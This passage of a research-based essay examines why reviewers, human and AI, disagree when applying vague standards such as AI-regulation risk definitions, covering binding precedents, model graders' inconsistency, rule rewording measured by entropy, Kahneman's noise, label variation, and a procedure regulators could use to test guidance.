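Chen and Zhang tested whether past decisions guide people better than written rules. Thirty-five members of three Reddit communities decided whether to keep or remove comments, and 60 other people rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. Some participants worked from the relevant guidelines. The others saw 15 similar past cases and marked which ones were true precedents, and the decisions in the cases they marked determined the answer. An answer counted as accurate if it matched the decision or rating already on record for that community or group.

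Precedents outperformed rules in four of the five groups, by 16 to 23 percentage points. Language models doing the same tasks gained 21 to 33 points in those four groups. In the fifth group, a Reddit community that judges people's behaviour in personal disputes, neither people nor models improved significantly. Chen and Zhang suggest that this community's moderators are more tolerant of ambiguous posts, so there was less for precedents to clarify.

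The participants who saw past cases also gave a verdict that didn't have to follow the precedents they had chosen. In the four groups that had benefited, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than those of people using rules. So the gain came from making precedents binding, and showing people similar cases did little by itself. This is discouraging for systems whose precedents are persuasive but not binding, like the Oversight Board's, or whose guidance offers examples to reason from, like the Commission's. The result was reversed in the fifth group, where free verdicts were 20 points more accurate than those of people using rules.

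Binding precedents may have worked partly because an answer based on several earlier decisions averages out some of the noise in each, even if the reviewer chose the precedents badly. The precedents and the correct answers came from the same communities, so "accurate" here means consistent with what a community had done before. If a community had always been wrong about something, this method would reproduce the error and still score well. Chen and Zhang did not report how often two participants agreed with each other, though people who match the same record more often will usually match each other more often too.

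They also simulated retrieving fewer cases. Accuracy stopped improving at about three cases in one group and five in another, but was still improving at ten in a third. Results with only one or three cases were erratic. A regulator with a dozen decisions on file will therefore probably benefit less than a Reddit community with thousands.

In *Case Repositories* (2023), Feng and colleagues proposed deliberately building a precedent file to guide the behaviour of AI models. Domain experts, members of the public and language models would assemble cases that record a community's values. The paper describes this process but doesn't test whether it makes reviewers agree more. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains that the approach is attractive because people can often agree about a particular case while disagreeing about the principle behind it. Its author has since begun working with the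 team, so this is a sympathetic account.

### Whether language models agree on vague rules

A language model could serve as a cheap second reviewer, but different models can often disagree about whether a response complies with a rule, even though they learned from much the same text. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, tested five openly available models on 56 rules adapted from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. Each model judged whether the AI's side of 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in more than 85% of them.

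These figures somewhat overstate the disagreement, since a 4–1 split counts the same as a 3–2 split, even though six of the ten pairs of models still agree in a 4–1 split. The models are also old now. But the rules resemble those in safety policies, and this is one of the few experiments to use real AI standards.

He and colleagues tried two remedies borrowed from law. One was to give every model the same instruction for interpreting a rule, such as reading it narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, this usually reduced disagreement, although for one rule only a few of the 12 instructions helped. But the choice of instruction often changed the verdict. A regulator would get more agreement by telling all its reviewers to read "significant" narrowly, or by telling them all to read it broadly, but the choice would change which systems they approved.

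The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. A model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that produced the least disagreement among 12 simulated interpreters (in fact one model with 12 different instructions). They measured disagreement by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_y p_y \log_2 p_y$$

Here *p<sub>y</sub>* is the share of interpreters who give answer *y*. Entropy is 0 if all 12 agree, 1 if they split evenly and about 0.41 if one dissents. On 5,000 new conversations, the wording "must minimize overall threats to humanity" had an average entropy of 0.41, as if one interpreter dissented every time. The average entropy fell to 0.03 with "must prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", as if one interpreter dissented once in every 12 or 13 conversations.

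That is a large improvement, but the new rule may not be clearer about hard cases. Another rule originally required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, and the revision required only that they not "promote or condone" them. A soup recipe arguably fails the first version, since it opposes nothing, but plainly satisfies the second. Most chatbot conversations have nothing to do with torture, so the interpreters could agree on nearly all of them by answering "complies". Entropy is not corrected for chance agreement, so this would count as success. Seven people checked the revisions, and for each final version most of them saw no substantial change in meaning, but the soup example suggests that a revision can increase agreement by making a rule less demanding.

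### Language models as second reviewers

Models differ in strictness, much as people do. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026), five models graded written reports, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.08 to 0.17 for clarity and 0.22 to 0.30 for usefulness. Much of the disagreement came from one severe grader, GPT-5.4. Without it, alpha rose to 0.26 and 0.34, which is still very low.

A model can also judge the same case differently when asked again. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured this using a game where players propose actions and a referee decides how hard each one is. A die roll then determines whether the action succeeds. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed and had AI referees rule on the same 378 actions again. Under one method, the referee started from a number in the rulebook and could adjust it, while under the other it chose the number itself.

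| Share of outcomes that changed | Referee adjusts the rulebook's number | Referee chooses the number |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, run again | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, run again | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Opus 5 replaced by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.7% | 17.5% |

When the referee chose the number, switching to a competitor's model changed only slightly more outcomes than rerunning the same model. Most of the apparent disagreement between the two models was therefore variation between runs. Before comparing a model's verdict with a human's, a regulator should run the model several times to check whether its verdict is stable.

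Unsurprisingly, the referees were much more consistent when given a starting number. But Epstein did not measure which rulings were right, and a bad starting number would have made them consistently wrong. Most of the changes also did not show up in the success rates. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, 24 from failure to success and 16 from success to failure, so the number of successes rose by only eight.

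A model's verdict is therefore a poor substitute for a second human's, but it may help decide which files need a second reviewer. In Shang and colleagues' study of AI agents, the models' majority verdict matched the human one much more often when the models were unanimous than when they were split. A regulator could record its human reviewer's decision, run several models on the same file, and send the file to a second person if the models split or disagreed with the reviewer. It should also send some of the undisputed files, because people and models can make the same mistake. None of these experiments tested whether human reviewers make fewer errors when a model checks their work.

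### A procedure for a regulator

An AI regulator could combine these methods and test whether they work. It would start by choosing about 50 past files under one standard, such as claims that a hiring tool poses no "significant risk of harm". At least half should be borderline, because reviewers will agree on easy files whatever guidance they have. Six reviewers would read every file separately, without seeing the company's own conclusion. Each would record a verdict, what they measured, where they drew the line and what they assumed about missing facts. A month later, each would decide ten of the files again.

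The regulator would then publish both kappa and the full counts, with separate figures for easy and borderline files, and look for the causes of disagreement. If one reviewer rejects far more files than the rest, the group needs a borderline anchor case. If reviewers made different assumptions, the regulator should add a question about the missing fact to the application form. If they measured different things, the regulator has to specify in the guidance which one to measure. If reviewers often contradict their own earlier answers, the regulator should assign more than one reviewer to each borderline file.

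Next, the reviewers would discuss the disputed files, vote again in private and write up the results as precedents, including the dissents. *Does the Medium Matter?*, a study of medical students' essays, describes a similar cycle. Five raters scored essays separately, met to discuss their differences and amended a shared scoring guide. They repeated this until their ICC reached 0.80, which took 22 essays and three meetings. Stopping at a target inflates the result, because a group that keeps measuring small batches will eventually get a high ICC by chance.

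The retest therefore needs new files and preferably new reviewers, since the original six may agree because of what they said to each other rather than what they wrote down. Eight new reviewers could be split at random, four with the old guidance and four with the new, with two from each group reading each file. With 60 files, a rise in agreement from 60% to 75% could be chance, because the margin of error would be about 17 points. With 200 files, the margin would be about 9 points. The whole exercise would take around 1,160 readings, which at an hour each is two-thirds of one person's working year.

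To check accuracy, a separate panel of lawyers and engineers would decide some of the 200 files without seeing anyone's answers. If the newcomers with the new guidance agree more with each other but no more with the panel, the guidance probably hasn't made them more accurate. The panel can be wrong too, so the regulator should also compare any factual predictions with what happens after the systems go on sale. If the new guidance fails, the regulator can revise it, but will need to test the revision on files that neither the reviewers nor its drafters have seen.

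## When disagreement between reviewers is an error

Testing guidance on new files can show whether reviewers agree more often, but not whether they should agree. Some researchers treat disagreement as a defect to remove, while others want to preserve it as information. Defenders of vague rules accept some disagreement in exchange for flexibility.

### Disagreement as unfairness and cost

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein take the strictest view. In their book, as quoted by Econlib, they write that system noise "can create rampant injustice, high economic costs, and errors of many kinds". Even if a court's sentences are right on average, it has wronged the people it sentenced too harshly.

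The costs do not cancel out either. In their own summary of *Noise*, Sibony and Sunstein give the example of insurance premiums. An insurer loses customers when a premium is too high and loses money on claims when it is too low, so it can lose both ways even if its average premium is correct. Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, cites the book's finding that insurance executives expected their underwriters' figures to vary by about 10%, when the actual variation was about 55%. In the same interview, Kahneman gave the formula behind the argument:

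$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

If reviewers score a system's risk out of 100, scores that scatter by 15 points around the right answer are as bad, by this measure, as scores that are all 15 points too high.

Kahneman defines noise as "unwanted variability", mainly in an organisation that wants to decide "with one voice". He doesn't want all film reviewers to think alike, for example. His argument therefore applies only once somebody has decided that the organisation should give a single answer.

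### Disagreement as information

Researchers who collect labels for training AI models increasingly treat disagreement between annotators as a valuable source of information, a view described in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024). In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the different views can't all hold. Plank still counts slips of attention as errors.

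Majority votes hide this variation. If ten raters split 10–0 on one chatbot answer and 6–4 on another, a majority vote can label both "unsafe". The second answer may be ambiguous, or the raters may have different values, but the final label won't show that they disagreed. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, whom Plank cites, describe such splits as a range of reasonable interpretations. Plank wants researchers to publish every annotator's labels, even if only for part of the data.

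Much of the evidence comes from a language task that is only loosely comparable to applying a safety standard. Annotators read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) found that disagreements often persisted when they collected more ratings and varied the context. According to Plank, at least 20% of their data showed plausible variation.

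However, a split vote is an imperfect sign of ambiguity, because annotators can largely agree on an item that has a second reasonable reading. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) describes an item on which 82 of 100 annotators took technological advancement to imply advancement in electronics, although there are other kinds of technology.

Plank's argument also fits model training better than regulation, because a developer can train a model on the whole 6–4 split, while an authority has to decide whether or not a company is subject to the law.

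### Vagueness as flexibility

Defenders of discretion argue that a standard, unlike a rule, can fit cases its authors did not foresee. *Overcoming burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children*, the report of a 2008 conference, makes this case for the federal definition of "minimal risk". It acknowledges that ethics boards apply the definition inconsistently but advises against revising it. The participants thought a revision would be difficult and possibly counterproductive, because "the ambiguity guards against the risk of inflexible interpretation". They also worried that new legislation would politicise the definition.

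The report describes a case that shows the problems inconsistency can cause, a trial of oral insulin for children at high risk of type 1 diabetes. Fourteen review boards, including the coordinating university's, had approved the trial when another board objected. That board doubted that children who were not yet ill had a "condition", and thought that if they did, the glucose in a screening test would be dangerous. The local investigator replied that a 35 kg child would drink 61 grams of glucose in the test, less than the 64 grams in a medium orange drink from McDonald's, and supplied the funding institute's interpretation of "condition". The board approved the study six months after receiving it.

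The conference therefore defended a vague definition while asking for more uniform decisions. It recommended that professional societies write best-practice guides for common procedures. Boards could then agree about familiar procedures and still use their judgment on new ones. On this view, disagreement is a side effect of flexibility, and boards should reduce it where they can.

### Five developers of safety benchmarks

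People who build AI safety benchmarks are divided too. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five of them between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Between Rigor and Reality*. Two saw low agreement between raters as a fault to overcome, and one saw it as a feature of safety. The paper does not place the other two on either side.

One of the two people who saw disagreement as a fault had more than ten years' experience in evaluation and called reliability a "necessary but not sufficient condition for validity". The other had built a mental health benchmark and found that even clinical experts struggled to agree on what was harmful. He ran group training sessions and several rounds of annotation to bring their judgments closer together.

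The developer who saw disagreement as a feature gave the example of stereotypes, which differ between parts of the world. She thought a benchmark should cover the whole range of views instead of making raters agree on one.

Five interviews are enough to show that both views exist, but too few to estimate how common they are. Li and colleagues also recruited largely through their own professional network. The developers' jobs may have influenced their answers, since the one who welcomed disagreement specialises in pluralism.

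Covering the range of views also takes more than recruiting raters from different groups. *Who and What?* (2026) suggests that variation in labels may depend more on how individual raters react to particular items than on the raters' characteristics or the items alone. Some of the variation will be error. If a rater calls a sentence harmless only because she missed the word "not", a benchmark that keeps her answer treats a mistake as a legitimate view.

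### One tool and two authorities

Suppose the maker of the shift-planning tool described earlier sells it in two EU countries. One country's authority decides that the tool predicts workers' reliability and classes it as high-risk. The other country's authority decides that it predicts their availability and does not class it as high-risk.

By Kahneman's definition this is noise, because the EU wants its authorities to apply the Act uniformly. The maker faces expensive duties in only one of the two countries, and workers in the other lack protections that workers in the first have. If one authority is too strict and the other too lenient, their errors would affect different people and so would not cancel out.

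On Plank's view, the split is evidence that the guidelines don't clearly distinguish availability from reliability. The European Commission could respond by adding an example, but the maker still wouldn't know which duties it has.

The case for discretion is weaker here than in medical research, because the tool's class depends mainly on the provider's intended use, which is the same in both countries. One authority might still know that local employers punish staff who refuse shifts, and this could justify a different judgment about harm.

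The two authorities owe the maker the same treatment as any other company with the same tool, and enough notice to comply before anyone fines it. Either classification would meet these demands if both adopted it. If they chose high-risk, they should give the maker time to adjust, because it had relied on an official decision. They also owe the workers the right classification, so a quick agreement on the wrong one would not be enough, even if it satisfied the maker.

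The public should have a record of the dissent, because whoever next revises the guidelines needs to know that a competent authority read them differently, and why. In many courts, the majority's judgment binds the parties, but dissenting judges publish their reasons. The conference on research with children also published its divisions. Of the 55 participants who responded to the draft report, 28 approved it, 25 abstained and two dissented. Many of the abstentions came from officials with a conflict of interest or people who had missed the workshops on children. The report also lists the grounds for dissent, including a wish for fuller discussion of disagreements about minimal risk.

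When authorities publish a dissent, the losing company may put off complying because it expects the decision to be overturned. Authorities can reduce this risk by making clear that the decision applies until they replace it.

### Three tests

Before the two authorities settle their dispute, they can test what kind of disagreement it is by supplying missing facts, showing each reviewer the other's reasons, and asking the same reviewers to decide again later.

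| Cause of disagreement | After adding facts | After reading the other's reasons | Same reviewer, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different assumptions about the facts | Usually disappears | The assumption becomes visible | Usually the same answer |
| A slip or misreading | Usually remains | One reviewer withdraws | Often a different answer |
| Occasion difference | May remain | Either reviewer may change | Often a different answer |
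| Different values or readings of the standard | Remains | Both stand by their answers | The same answer |

The dispute over the insulin trial involved two disagreements. The worry about glucose was factual, and the comparison with a soft drink dealt with it. Whether a healthy child at high risk has a "condition" depended on what the word means, so no measurement could answer it.

Extra facts can change many judgments. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), a survey of research on toxic comments, cites a study in which raters' judgments of most comments changed once they saw the background. But extra facts can also increase disagreement. In *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023), people rated the similarity of word pairs and the toxicity of comments. For the most ambiguous tenth of items, adding context reduced ambiguity by 21% for word pairs and 26% for comments. When every item came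 with context, however, disagreement between raters rose by 2% for word pairs and 4% for comments. Authorities should therefore start by supplying the facts about which their reviewers made different assumptions.

The best evidence for the second test comes from the sentence task. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 sentence pairs that earlier annotators had disagreed about, and write a reason for each label. At least a month later, the same four judged all the reasons, including their own, without being told who had written them.

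Annotators upheld 89% of their own reasons. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after dropping labels that their original annotators no longer supported. It reached 0.69 when labels were instead kept only if other annotators accepted them, but some of that rise is automatic, because removing labels that others reject brings the rest closer together. An average of 1.28 different labels per pair remained even under this stricter filter. The original disagreement therefore included both errors and defensible views.

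One pair of sentences shows how hard it can be to separate errors from genuine disagreement. In the first sentence, newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and in the second, they could cost as much as $5. One of the four annotators labeled the pair a contradiction but later rejected their own reasoning. Two of the others accepted it, but Weber-Genzel and colleagues still count the label as an error because the annotator who gave it withdrew it.

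Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, analysed the same data using two definitions of error. The odds that a label differed from the consensus were about nine times higher on ambiguous items, but the odds that the person who gave the label later rejected it were about a third lower. Chew and colleagues identified the ambiguous items from the labels themselves, so the first result partly follows from their method.

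Reviewers can also discuss their reasons directly. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018), online workers discussed disputed cases in groups of two or three and could declare a case irresolvable. Discussion improved accuracy on a task with known answers. Groups were less likely to settle a case when members attributed their disagreement to a fuzzy definition, contradictory evidence or personal taste. But they named the cause after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree. The psychiatrists who explained their different clinical outlooks in interviews never discussed disputed cases this way, so it is unclear how many of their ratings they would have kept.

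The third test shows how much disagreement comes from reviewers' own inconsistency. Suppose each reviewer has a settled view of every file but departs from it at random 10% of the time. A reviewer who decides a file twice will give the same answer 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and two reviewers with identical views will disagree on 18% of files. If two reviewers actually disagree on 40%, the share of files on which their settled views conflict, *d*, follows from:

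$$0.18(1-d) + 0.82d = 0.40$$

This gives a *d* of about 0.34, so the reviewers have conflicting views on about a third of the files. Without the repeated decisions, an auditor might assume the reviewers have conflicting views on all 40%.

A reviewer may give a stable answer without having thought it through. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that one of the four annotators in the sentence data chose "neutral" most often and another chose "contradiction" most often. Either could be answering out of habit. The test therefore works best together with the second one, in which reviewers defend their answers.

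If the two authorities still disagree about the rota tool after all three tests, more review probably won't settle it. The European Commission can choose an interpretation in its guidance, and the Court of Justice can make one binding.

### A precise rule that is wrong

The authorities could end the dispute with a more precise rule. If they classed shift-planning tools as high-risk whenever the software stores workers' names, any two reviewers would agree, because they would only have to look at the database.

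Suppose there are 100 such tools, of which 20 are dangerous. Under the vague standard, each reviewer independently misjudges 15% of the tools. Thirty of the tools store names, but only eight of those are dangerous.

| | Vague standard | Precise rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tools on which two reviewers disagree | 26 | 0 |
| Dangerous tools that a reviewer misses | 3 | 12 |
| Safe tools that a reviewer classes as high-risk | 12 | 22 |
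| Total errors per reviewer | 15 | 34 |

The precise rule produces perfect agreement but more than twice as many errors as the vague standard. Every authority applying it misses the same 12 dangerous tools, so no conflicting decision reveals the problem. Under the vague standard, two authorities working independently would both miss a given dangerous tool only about 2% of the time. Companies could also escape the precise rule by replacing names with staff numbers.

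Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein accept that reducing noise can create bias. Their example, according to the study guide SuperSummary, is a hospital where every doctor prescribes aspirin whatever the patient needs. They also acknowledge serious concerns about methods that make it hard for people to get a fair hearing, in a passage quoted by Heller in *Impersonal Rules vs Discretion and Kadi Justice*.

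Some precise rules do work well. Kahneman told Nesterak that the Apgar score, a short checklist for assessing newborn babies, removes almost all the noise between doctors. It can be harder to tell whether a rule has improved decisions. After US sentencing guidelines became advisory in 2005, Kahneman said, noise returned to roughly its earlier level and judges were happier, but neither change shows whether sentences were more just before or after.

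A regulator can test a precise rule before adopting it by applying it to files that a careful panel has already decided. It can also let reviewers depart from the rule if they write down their reasons. This will bring back some disagreement but also show where the rule fails. If reviewers keep making the same exception for tools that identify workers by staff number, the regulator should rewrite the rule.
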